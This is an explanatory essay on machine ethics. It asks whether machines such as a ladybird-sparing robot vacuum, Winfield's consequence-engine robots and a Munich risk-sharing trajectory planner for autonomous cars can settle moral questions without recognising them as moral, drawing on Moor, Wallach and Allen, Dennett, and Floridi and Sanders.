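# Can a Technology Decide Ethical Questions Without Any Awareness That They Are Ethical?

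## What would it mean to decide an ethical question without being aware that it is one?

Machine ethics is a field on the border of philosophy and computer science. It studies machines that take decisions of moral importance: how engineers might build them, and whether they should. The field took shape in the 2000s, and one of its basic puzzles is whether a machine could take such decisions well while nothing in it registered that they were moral decisions. ("Moral" and "ethical" mean the same thing here. The moral quality of an act or outcome is whatever makes it right or wrong, good or bad.)

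The question arises even with a household appliance. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up any small thing in its path, including insects, so a ladybird crossing the carpet dies. Oliver Bendel, a machine ethicist at a Swiss business school, wanted one that would stop for ladybirds. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) described the design, and later that year three of his students built a small mobile prototype from ready-made modules, with rules written in Java. According to *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (Bendel, 2019), the prototype could detect ladybirds "or similar objects" and interrupted its work while one was present.

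*Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (Bendel, 2016) sets out the rule for stopping as a short chain of questions. The vacuum cleaner checks whether anything is on the track ahead and, if so, whether it is an animal, and then how big it is and what kind. If nothing is ahead, it carries on cleaning. It also carries on if it detects a cat, which cannot fit up the nozzle, but stops for a ladybird, which can. The difficult part is recognising a ladybird, and for that Bendel planned to combine a colour sensor for the red or yellow, a pattern detector for the spots and image recognition for the whole animal. Relying on one check would be risky because a piece of pizza, which the machine should vacuum up, can also be red with dots on it.

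The moral part of the design is in its written comments. Bendel asks designers to attach these to the questions in the tree, giving the moral, economic or safety reasons for each one. A moral comment might be that harmless and useful animals should not die for the sake of a clean floor. The comments help the developer justify the design and could go into the owner's manual, but the machine does not use them. It would stop for the same beetles if they were all deleted. Bendel adds that a vacuum cleaner that could classify objects ahead of it could also save fallen jewellery or dropped money. That would take the same routine with another entry in the list, and nothing in the routine would mark the beetle as a moral matter and the jewellery as a matter of property.

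### Four senses of "aware"

Whether LADYBIRD is aware of anything depends on which of four things we mean by "aware". Much of the disagreement about moral machines comes from people switching between these meanings.

The least demanding is *tracking*. A fact is morally relevant if it counts morally for or against an option, as the fact that someone will be hurt does. A system tracks such a fact when its decisions vary with it, whatever goes on inside the system. The ordinary vacuum cleaner does not track the lives of beetles, since it responds to a beetle and a crumb in the same way. LADYBIRD does track them, through colour and shape, and a smoke alarm tracks danger to the people in a house through particles in the air. Both devices rely on a stand-in for the thing that matters, and both go wrong when one is present without the other. For example, the alarm sounds for burnt toast, and LADYBIRD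 may halt for the pizza.

*Recognition* requires more. The system has to represent the fact as a moral reason, as a person does who thinks "there's a beetle, I shouldn't kill it". LADYBIRD's "stop" branch links beetles to not proceeding, but that doesn't make it such a representation. A printer that halts when the paper runs out contains the same kind of link, and nobody credits the printer with a reason of any sort. LADYBIRD, like the smoke alarm, therefore tracks a fact without recognising it as a moral reason.

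*Understanding* means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to explain it and apply the explanation to new cases. Some owners use a vacuum cleaner specifically to get rid of spiders, and Bendel allows the design to make an exception for spiders and flies, while conceding that this contradicts the animal-friendly idea. Bendel needed understanding to see that contradiction. The machine would spare some animals and suck up others without any conflict arising in it.

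The last kind of awareness is *feeling*, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. Being in pain or feeling guilty is like something for the person experiencing it. There is no good reason to suppose that being a smoke alarm is like anything.

An ordinary adult has all four, though not at every moment (people step on beetles without noticing). Psychopaths are harder to classify. On the usual description, they can say which acts are wrong and behave accordingly when it benefits them, which amounts to tracking and at least a limited form of recognition. They feel their own pain, but little or no guilt or sympathy. People disagree about whether psychopaths understand morality or have only learned what others call wrong, which is part of a larger disagreement about whether moral understanding requires feeling.

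The four do not form a hierarchy with feeling at the top. A cat playing with a beetle presumably feels plenty, but it recognises no moral reason to stop. Saying that a machine decides "without any awareness" can therefore be a fairly modest claim or a very strong one. The machine might lack feeling and still represent some facts as moral reasons, or it might, like LADYBIRD, have nothing beyond tracking.

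### Who decides, the machine or its designer?

Some people object to saying that a machine "decides" anything. Bendel keeps the word but means little by it: the robot selects one of several options that others have laid out for it, and does so neither freely nor consciously. (He adds that human decisions are often not free or conscious either.)

"Autonomous" also has to be taken in a weaker sense than it has in moral philosophy, where an autonomous person governs their own life by principles they accept. In robotics, a system is autonomous if it acts in a given situation without anyone operating it. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, treats this as a matter of degree. A system becomes more autonomous as its behaviour becomes more flexible, especially if it can learn. The machines that matter for the argument are autonomous in this sense, because they act unattended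 and their designers did not fix each outcome individually.

One objection is that the designer makes every decision. Bendel chose to let ladybirds live, and the vacuum cleaner carries out that choice. Misselhorn answers with board games. A chess program plays far better than the people who wrote it, so they can hardly have picked its moves. Go provides a stronger example. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat some of the world's best professionals, trained on records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and improved by playing against itself. A later system, MuZero, learned several board games without being taught the rules. The programmers supplied a procedure for choosing moves but could not foresee every move it would choose, so Misselhorn thinks it makes sense to call such a system an agent.

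The comparison shows that designers need not choose each outcome, but not that they leave the aim to the machine. People decided that AlphaGo should play to win, and none of its surprising moves changed that. The comparison also overlooks that, after a hard moral choice, people may go on disagreeing about what a good result would have been. In Go, a move that no one foresaw can still prove to be a good one because the game ends with a result nobody disputes.

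The comparison hardly works for LADYBIRD. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach, one of the founders of machine ethics, grants that designers of simple applications can anticipate every situation and program a response to each, but argues that the real difficulty begins with machines that will meet circumstances nobody anticipated. LADYBIRD's tree of a few questions is a simple application, so the protest is nearly right in its case, although Bendel never decided that a particular slice of pizza should stay on the floor.

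Designers have even less control over a machine's decisions when it learns from examples. Between 2019 and 2020, a team at Bendel's school built a robot lawnmower that stops for hedgehogs, because commercial robot mowers repeatedly kill young ones in the dark. Robophilosophy's *The Robot Called HAPPY HEDGEHOG* describes how a thermal camera finds a warm object and image recognition, trained on hundreds of photographs, checks whether it is a hedgehog. The designers still chose the policy of stopping, but whether the blades stop for a given animal in poor light depends on what the software learned from the photographs, which nobody wrote down.

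A large system may have no single designer. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, observe that hundreds of engineers in separate teams and companies contribute to one machine, so perhaps no person or group fully understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. As a small example, they describe how Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and did not try to use a certain credit card until he needed fuel near the Pacific. The pump rejected it. The card company's computer had flagged the account because the card had turned up almost 2,000 miles from home with no trail of purchases on the way. Allen called the company and explained, and a human agent removed the flag.

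Somebody had approved a general way of spotting fraud, and the computer applied it when it refused Allen a tank of petrol. No employee made that decision, and nothing in the computer represented a stranded driver as a reason for leniency. Little was at stake that day. But Allen and colleagues also ask how people would feel if an automated medical system turned down a relative's life-saving operation, and that decision could have exactly the same structure.

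### Kinds of ethical agent

Two classifications turn up again and again in this literature, and both help to locate machines like these. The philosopher James Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorts agents by what they can do:

- An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
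- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually to do with safety, built into its design. Moor's examples include the cockpit device that warns pilots when the ground is near.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor takes an example from fiction, the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before acting.
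- A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity for mental states that are about something. A normal adult is the standard case.

The ordinary vacuum cleaner is an impact agent. LADYBIRD is an implicit one, because stopping for a beetle is a good example of what Moor calls "designed reflexes". Moor wanted researchers to aim at explicit agents, which he thought could act *from* ethical principles and not merely in accordance with them. The distinction is Kant's. A merchant who charges fair prices because it is right acts from duty, while one who does so only because it is good for business merely acts in accordance with it. In 2009, well before language models could argue a moral case in prose, Moor still considered a sophisticated explicit agent futuristic.

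Moor also asks how explicit ethical agents could really do ethics without any awareness of what they are doing, and replies that consciousness is not needed. His position still leaves a good deal of awareness in place. An explicit agent, by definition, identifies ethical information, and Moor hopes that ethics might one day be "understood by a machine". He is prepared to do without feeling, but he is not defending a machine that merely tracks ethical considerations, and he says that to aim only for implicit agents is to be "content with too little". Citing Moor in support of a machine with no inkling that its decisions are moral therefore overstates his position.

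In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen classify devices on two scales instead of into four kinds. One scale is autonomy, or how much a device does without a person directing it. The other is ethical sensitivity, or how much morally relevant facts affect what it does. A hammer has neither. The scales are independent, and Misselhorn gives examples of devices that are high on one and low on the other. An autopilot has a great deal of autonomy but little or no ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, has a great deal of ethical sensitivity but almost no autonomy, since it takes no action on a patient.

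At the lower end of the scale, "sensitivity" can only mean tracking, not recognition. The magazine Yale Scientific, presenting Wallach's scheme, explains sensitivity as the inputs a technology can use in making decisions. Its example is a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. In a frail person's flat in January, temperature is a morally relevant fact, and the thermostat tracks it very well without recognising anything.

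The two scales come with a distinction between operational and functional morality. A device has *operational morality* when its good behaviour comes entirely from its designers, as with a child safety lock or LADYBIRD. It has *functional morality* when it itself has "the capacity for assessing and responding to moral challenges", whatever its inner life may be. It is unclear how demanding this standard is. According to Misselhorn, Wallach and Allen count even the autopilot as functionally moral, which seems generous for something with hardly any ethical sensitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* argues more generally that weak notions of machine ethics risk counting things as "having an ethics" that would not normally qualify, while strong notions may describe no existing machine.

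The most worrying systems have a lot of autonomy but little ethical sensitivity. Allen and colleagues called the driverless trains of their day "ethically oblivious". They write that a system that causes harm unknowingly may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but that this does little to protect the people it might harm.

### Two questions in one

Whether a technology can decide ethical questions without awareness is partly a question of competence. Could a machine that only tracks, or one that recognises moral reasons but feels nothing, settle such questions as well as a capable person does? Moor treats this as an empirical question, to be answered one area at a time. One could compare the machine's decisions with people's or ask the machine to justify them, and he prefers the second test because people disagree so often about the right answer. The choice matters because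 LADYBIRD might pass the first test, making the same decisions about ladybirds as any considerate householder, but would fail the second because it could not justify them. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that machines will reach full moral competence but thinks artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted domains of public morality, where picking out the morally relevant features of a situation plays a smaller part.

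The other question is whether people should rely on such a machine, and competence does not settle it. Moor points out that a robot might be perfectly able to choose what someone eats next, and she would still be justified in wanting to choose for herself. In other cases, relying on a machine can be justified. After Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans in 2005, the human relief effort was so badly run that, in Moor's view, a machine might have distributed help more competently and fairly. It would only have had to be a better judge of moral questions than the people in charge, even if it was not an especially good one.

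## How can a machine be programmed to settle a moral question?

Bendel could write LADYBIRD's rule as a short decision tree because the vacuum cleaner meets few kinds of object and can only stop or carry on. A tree becomes unmanageable when a machine has dozens of options and the outcome of each depends on what other people do next. Designers of such machines often have them calculate a score for each option instead. They choose what the machine senses, what counts as harm, and how to combine harms that fall on different people. The machine then settles who should bear a risk by taking the option with the lowest score.

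### A robot that keeps others out of a hole

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, built an early working example with two colleagues. They call its central component a "consequence engine" (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014, *Towards an Ethical Robot*). The robot has a simulation of itself and its surroundings, including anyone moving nearby. Before acting, it tests its possible next moves in the simulation to predict how each would turn out for itself and for the others.

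In one example, a person is walking towards a hole and a robot has four possible moves. Its designers give each outcome a danger score: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A short rule then selects the move. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the move that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, which is bad for both of them but keeps her out of the hole.

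The robot's choice depends on the designers' decision to score a collision as 4 for her. If they had thought any collision with a person was as bad as a fall and scored it 10, every entry in the last column would be 10. Since the program only compares the numbers, it would treat her as "equally safe" in all four cases, and the robot would stand still or drive off to the left while she fell in.

For the physical test, the team used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. Robot A had the consequence engine, and a second robot, H, stood in for the person. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, and H could not detect it. H's infrared sensors made it swerve around obstacles, though, so A could rescue it by getting in its way. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds ahead. Because there were so many moves, the team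 scored them with a formula. One term drew A towards its destination, and a stronger one drew it towards any robot the simulation showed to be in danger.

Winfield and colleagues ran three sets of trials. In the first, A was alone in the arena and always avoided the hole. In the second, H was heading for the hole, and every time A left its route, deflected H and then continued to its destination. In the third, the team added another robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole, so that two "people" needed rescuing at once. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in 19 (about 58%), including 3 (9%) in which it saved both, and saved neither in the other 14. In one failed run, the engine gave neither H nor H2 priority, and A tried to reach both but reached neither.

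The successes were largely luck. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the simulation sometimes showed the danger to one before the danger to the other, and A went to the one whose danger appeared first. The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between them because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That was scrupulous, but it meant that small differences in timing settled which robot A saved. Even an arbitrary rule, such as always going to the one on the left, would probably have saved one of the robots in many of the 14 failures.

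### One line of code

Later work on the same design shows how small the moral part of such a program can be. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used two humanoid robots. One played a person who had to pick the right button out of two, and the other was her assistant, which had the answer. The assistant could do nothing, go to either button, or point at either button. For each of the five options, it predicted where both robots would end up. It then converted each robot's predicted distance from the wrong button into a desirability score between 0 and 1, giving each option one score for the person and one for the assistant.

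One line of code determined which score counted. In the ethical version, the assistant maximised the person's score, and waved and pointed whenever she set off towards the wrong button. When the researchers changed the line so that the assistant's own score counted, it went to the right button itself and ignored her. When they put a minus sign in front of the person's score, it left her alone if she was heading for the wrong button and pointed her to it if she was heading for the right one.

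All three versions predicted the person's actions in the same way. The robot needed a model of what she would do in order to help her, and it used the same model to work out how to make her lose. A human assistant told to "now do the opposite" would at least notice that something had changed. The robot had no equivalent of noticing, because its program contained no reason for helping her that the minus sign could contradict.

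Engineers can at least check that a machine follows the priorities they gave it. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine with a strict ranking in place of a weighted score. Their version keeps only the actions that are best for humans, then picks from those the ones best for the robot. A program called a model checker went through every combination of predicted outcomes for four possible actions and proved that the engine never selects an action that puts a human in the hole unless all the alternatives do too.

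The proof covers only whether the system obeys the ranking, not whether the ranking is a good one. Dennis and colleagues say their system presumes suitable priorities "have already been externally decided". Obeying the ranking also doesn't guarantee a good result. In a simple simulated world of 25 squares, one of the two humans still fell into the hole about 72% of the time. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, and by the time the danger appeared, the hole lay between it and the human. The engine evaluated only one action at a time, so it could not take into account that a harmless move now might prevent a rescue later.

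### Sharing out risk on the road

The consequence engine's ranking is easy to accept, since few people would object to putting humans before robots. On a road, people are at risk on every side, and a car that moves away from a cyclist may move closer to a lorry. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp tried to program a car to share out that risk fairly in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

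A trajectory is the path a car will follow over the next few seconds, including its speed at each point. The planner generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk each poses to every road user. It rules out those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless they all do. It then calculates a penalty for each remaining trajectory, follows the one with the lowest penalty, and repeats the process at the next time step.

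Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users are likely to go. Harm runs from 0, for a collision that injures nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible injury, and depends heavily on how much the collision changes a person's speed. The planner calculates this change by multiplying the speed at which the two parties collide by the other party's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 30 km/h hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 29 km/h and the car's by just over 1 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to convert such changes into the probability of a serious injury, with separate calculations for people inside and outside vehicles.

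The team also chose to leave property damage, age and gender out of the model, along with any judgment about whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They defend these omissions partly on ethical grounds, and the omissions fit with what regulators tend to consider. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that UN and EU rules focus mostly on physical harm to people.

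Besides the ceiling on acceptable risk, the planner uses four principles to compare trajectories:

- *Overall risk* is the average risk across all road users. The team calls this the Bayes principle, and it is the utilitarian part of the formula.
- *Equality* is the average difference between one road user's risk and another's.
- *Worst harm* is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely. It comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off, and the team calls it the maximin principle.
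- *Responsibility* is a discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small discount on theirs, because heavy, fast machines bring most of the danger to the road.

The planner multiplies each principle by a weight and combines them:

risk cost = *b* × overall risk + *e* × inequality + *m* × worst harm − *b* × responsibility discount

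It normally adds further costs for discomfort and slow progress. If no acceptable trajectory is left, it drops those and considers only risk.

### What a single weight decides

An invented example with two principles shows what the weights do. A car is approaching a pedestrian on a narrow street, with a parked van on the other side. Hitting the pedestrian would cause them a harm of 0.8, and hitting the van would cause the car's passenger a harm of 0.3. In manoeuvre A, the car keeps its line, with a 10% chance of hitting the pedestrian and a 2% chance of hitting the van. In manoeuvre B, it swerves, which cuts the chance of hitting the pedestrian to 2% but raises the chance of hitting the van to 25%.

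| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's risk | Passenger's risk | Total risk | Largest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.080 | 0.006 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| B | 0.016 | 0.075 | 0.091 | 0.075 |

A has the lower total risk, but B puts less risk on the person most at risk. Suppose the car scores each manoeuvre as *w* times the total risk plus (1 − *w*) times the largest individual risk, and chooses the one with the lower score. A then scores 0.080 + 0.006*w* and B scores 0.075 + 0.016*w*. The two are equal, at 0.083, when *w* is 0.5. The car chooses A if *w* is above 0.5, so the pedestrian bears most of the risk, and B if *w* is below 0.5, so the passenger bears most of it.

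People who set *w* high think that a small reduction in total risk can justify concentrating the risk on one person, while people who set it low would accept more total risk to protect whoever bears the most. Moral philosophers have long argued about this. The car multiplies by *w* just as it multiplies by a weight for smooth braking, and it cannot recognize that the number expresses a disputable view about fairness.

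The other ingredients matter as much as *w*. If the car's sensors and predictions had put the chance of hitting the pedestrian in manoeuvre A at 9% instead of 10%, A would have scored better on both measures, and the car would choose it whatever *w* was. Such a small error would be easy to make. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) still lists mistakes in perceiving and classifying objects as the main way self-driving systems on the road fail. Capping individual risk at 0.078 would rule out A at every value of *w*. The example defines "worst-off" by the largest risk, but the Munich planner's formula uses the largest harm regardless of probability. That harm is 0.8 for both manoeuvres, so that principle would not favour either.

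The example also treats the two people alike, so swapping them in the table would not change the scores. Yet the passenger chose to travel by car and benefits from the journey, while the pedestrian is only walking home. Someone who thinks this matters might prefer B at every value of *w*. No value of *w* can express that opinion, so the formula would need another term, such as the planner's discount for the occupants of motor vehicles, and a person would first have to see the need for it.

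### What the planner did in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They gave the principles equal weight, except for responsibility, which they left out because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was significantly lower under the ethical one.

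The team used equal weights as a placeholder and wanted society to choose the real ones. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, began this work with an online survey of nine questions, each offering two ways of distributing risk between two people. In one question, option A gave the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the second unhurt. Option B gave the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm. The total risk is 0.48 in both options. B is better on equality because it spreads the risk, while A is better on worst harm because nobody can suffer more than 0.6.

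After he had removed people who clicked through too quickly, 247 participants remained, most of them young men and many of them German. On average, their answers implied a weight of 53.5% for overall risk, 34.7% for worst harm and 11.7% for equality, though individuals varied widely. Geisslinger put these averages into the planner, ran it through 2,000 scenarios and added up the harm from all the simulated accidents. He did the same for each principle on its own:

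| Planner | Harm to the car's side | Harm to other road users | Part of this suffered by pedestrians and cyclists | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Risk ignored | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Overall risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

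Many of these scenarios were deliberately dangerous, so the figures are not accident rates, but they do show how the planners compare. Switching from the selfish planner to the one using the survey weights more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, and increased the harm on the car's side by about 6%. Most of the benefit to pedestrians and cyclists came from counting other people's risk at all. The planner that only minimised overall risk did almost as well for them, and had the lowest total harm.

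The worst-harm principle produced the most surprising result. It was meant to protect the worst-off, but it caused more than three times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as simply minimising overall risk. The likely reason is that it ignores probability, so the car will accept a much likelier crash to avoid a very improbable one that is only slightly worse. A designer who chose this principle to protect vulnerable people would have exposed them to more harm, and would have found this out only by running the simulation.

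The survey did not ask about the weight that the planner uses to balance risk against keeping to the intended speed and route. Geisslinger took this weight from experiments with a baseline planner and kept it fixed. It helps determine how much danger the car will create to arrive on time, arguably a bigger moral question than how to balance equality against overall risk. Allen and colleagues observed in 2006 that, until recently, designers had not considered the values they were building into technology. In this planner, some of those values had become explicit, but others were still among the engineering settings.

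### What has followed

When the planner came out, TUM (2023), the team's university, said it had tested the software only in simulation and planned to try it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR. Other researchers have since reused parts of the formula. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), for example, puts the terms for overall risk, equality and worst harm into a driving program that learns by trial and error.

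The planner also drew criticism from Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), who responded in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the objection as twofold: the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and the principles can directly oppose each other. Conflict between principles is hardly a flaw in itself, since the weights exist to deal with it. Taking a principle out of context is more serious, as the result for worst harm suggests.

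Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection, that the planner estimates everyone's risk from what the car can perceive. Suppose the car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The planner rates the manoeuvre as safe because the car has tracked the other vehicle all along. But the other driver has only just seen the car and has little idea what it will do next.

For each other road user, their alternative calculates the risk of a collision with the car twice, once from the car's side and once from the other's, and minimises the average. In 683 simulated scenarios, the car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than when it considered only its own side, and the risk to each other road user fell by between 8.4% and 22.3%. These figures depend on how uncertain the other drivers are assumed to be, which the researchers set by hand at one of three levels. The car estimates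 how predictable it is to others by calculating how widely another driver's guesses about its path would be spread. The researchers call this estimate "a form of self-reflection". With it, the car drives more considerately but is no closer to recognising that inconsiderate driving is wrong.

### Where the moral thinking took place

Some critics say that robots like Winfield's are just very safe, not ethical. Winfield, Michael and colleagues reply in *Machine Ethics* with the case of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole. The act keeps the child safe, but it is also moral because of the intention behind it. They accept that robots have no intentions, and argue that an ethical robot embodies the good intentions of its designers. This defends the word "ethical" by attributing the moral thinking to the designers, and the details of these systems support that attribution.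 People decided that a collision scores 4 and a fall 10, that a scratched door counts for nothing and a broken leg for a lot, and how much equality matters, while the machine made predictions and did the arithmetic.

That contribution is substantial, because no designer knew in advance which trajectory the car would take in a given scenario, just as AlphaGo's programmers didn't know which moves it would make. The car could also reach a result that none of its designers would have worked out in time. In that sense it does settle the question. But if somebody renamed "harm" as "fuel" throughout the code, the car would drive exactly the same way. These machines track the features their designers chose, and the calculation doesn't require them to recognise those features as moral reasons.

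This matters when a situation has a morally relevant feature that nobody encoded. Usually the feature has no effect. Imagine a repair worker who walks towards a hole because she means to climb down into it. The consequence engine would give her descent a 10 and send the robot to block her every time she tried. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limitation in their own version, which rates an outcome as equally bad whatever the circumstances. The Munich planner's scale of harm measures only injuries to people, so it does not count harm to a dog in the road.

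Designers sometimes leave a feature out on purpose, and the omission has drawbacks. Because the planner ignores age, it cannot favour a young pedestrian over an old one, but it also cannot give a frail man of 85 the extra room that a considerate driver would, even though the same collision is more likely to kill him. *Machine Ethics* uses frailty as an example of something a care robot ought to perceive, since it changes how much danger a person is in. There are good reasons both for ignoring age and for taking frailty into account, and neither machine could weigh them.

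An omission can also make a feature that designers did encode count against the person it concerns. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of one pedestrian who runs into the road out of carelessness and another who does so while fleeing for his life from a pursuer. Both have broken the same traffic rule, so under the responsibility principle the planner would discount the risk to both. The second man has an excellent excuse, but the formula has no term for it, so the car would give his safety less weight than that of someone waiting at the kerb.

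## What is the argument that no mind is needed?

The rescuing robot and the Munich planner both settle who will bear a risk, and neither represents anything as a moral reason. Several philosophers and engineers think that moral decisions can do without a mind much more widely. Put together, their reasons make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Which option is right depends on features of the situation, such as who might be hurt, how badly and how probably.
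2. A machine can detect those features and weigh them against each other by mechanical means.
3. Reaching the right decision takes nothing else.
4. So a machine can reach the right decision without any awareness that the question is a moral one.

"Awareness" in the conclusion covers recognition, understanding and feeling, but not tracking, which the machine does have.

Hardly anyone disputes that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, a principle philosophers call supervenience. If it was wrong to shove one passenger on a station platform and right to shove another, something else about the two cases must have differed. Perhaps a sign was about to fall on the second passenger. But supervenience guarantees only that the morally relevant features exist. The list of them might be endless, and perhaps no instrument could pick them out.

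The premise about detecting and weighing is therefore riskier. Cruelty is harder to measure than speed or mass, because a cruel remark and a friendly insult can use the same words, and people often tell them apart by seeing what would be bad about one of them. A machine that had to do the same would need recognition. Some philosophers go further and deny that rules can capture moral judgement. Still, the premise doesn't have to hold everywhere. If a machine can detect everything that matters in one kind of case, it can decide cases of that kind without awareness.

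The claim that a moral decision can be made without a mind depends on what "decision" means. A pocket calculator can correctly multiply 12 by 12 without knowing what a number is. If a moral decision is a result in the same sense, the claim is plausible. But if it means choosing an option *because* it is right, the claim is false by definition, since that requires recognising that the option is right.

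Even on the first reading, the premises describe the machine only at the moment it decides. As with the Munich planner, awareness can be absent at the place and time of the decision but still have been essential earlier. Anyone who thinks no mind is needed at any stage has to explain how a machine could become good at a task without a designer who understood the task.

### Competence without comprehension

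The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Darwin had already explained how this could happen. A Victorian critic complained that Darwin's theory implied something absurd, that it was possible to make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought this was an excellent summary of the theory, because natural selection produces wings and eyes by keeping whatever happens to work, and nobody has to understand why it works.

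Dennett saw the same idea in the work of Alan Turing. In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person whose job was to do calculations, and employers wanted people who understood arithmetic. Turing showed how to break a calculation into steps so simple that a machine could carry them out with no idea what arithmetic is. Dennett called what Darwin and Turing had discovered "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argued that comprehension is built from such competences and arrives late, if at all. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound.

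If arithmetic can be done without comprehension, perhaps ethics can too, but the cuckoo, another of Dennett's favourite animals, shows a difficulty. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. This gets it more food, but the chick doesn't know that. Natural selection made cuckoos good at killing their nestmates because those that did so left more descendants. A mindless process can therefore produce a skill, but the skill will serve whatever the process rewards. For a machine to become skilled at acting well, the process would have to reward acting well, and the obvious way to arrange that is for someone who can tell good actions from bad ones to choose the rewards.

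Dennett also did not think that competence makes something a moral agent. In *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), an essay about the murderous computer in the film *2001*, he argued that moral responsibility requires higher-order mental states, such as beliefs about one's own beliefs. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played superbly but showed little sign of having such states.

### Morality without minds

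The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J.W. Sanders were willing to call much simpler machines moral agents. Philosophers had traditionally divided evils into moral ones, such as torture, and natural ones, such as earthquakes. Their paper *Artificial Evil* (2001) drew attention to hybrid cases involving autonomous software. Their *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) proposed a "mind-less morality" that would apply to people, animals, organisations and programs.

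Their main tool is the *level of abstraction*, a chosen set of things to observe about a system. They illustrate it with three people talking about a car. A collector mentions its single owner and its anti-theft device, a mechanic mentions the replacement engine and the worn leather, and an economist mentions the cost of parts. Each describes the same object through different observations. Floridi and Sanders think that the question "Is this an agent?" likewise has no answer until someone says which observations count. At the level they choose, an agent has three properties:

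- *Interactivity*: the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: the agent can change its own state without anything outside prompting the change.
- *Adaptability*: the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

One of their examples is Menace, a machine that the AI researcher Donald Michie made out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of about 300 positions, with coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After the game, the operator removes one bead for each move Menace made if it lost, adds one for each if it drew, and adds three for each if it won. With enough games, Menace stops losing.

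Someone who watches a single game sees that Menace is interactive and autonomous but doesn't see it learn, so at that level it is not an agent. Over a long tournament the observer also sees it learn, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who opens the boxes sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, and at that level it is again not an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept all three verdicts but deny that this makes agency a matter of taste, because some levels suit a given purpose better than others.

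To be a moral agent, an agent need only be able to act in ways that cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two agents through a hospital's security camera. Both monitor a patient, make decisions and revise their methods after successes and failures. One kills the patient and the other cures her. One agent is a human being and the other is a program, but the camera doesn't show which is which. Anyone who counts one as a moral agent on this evidence must therefore count the other too.

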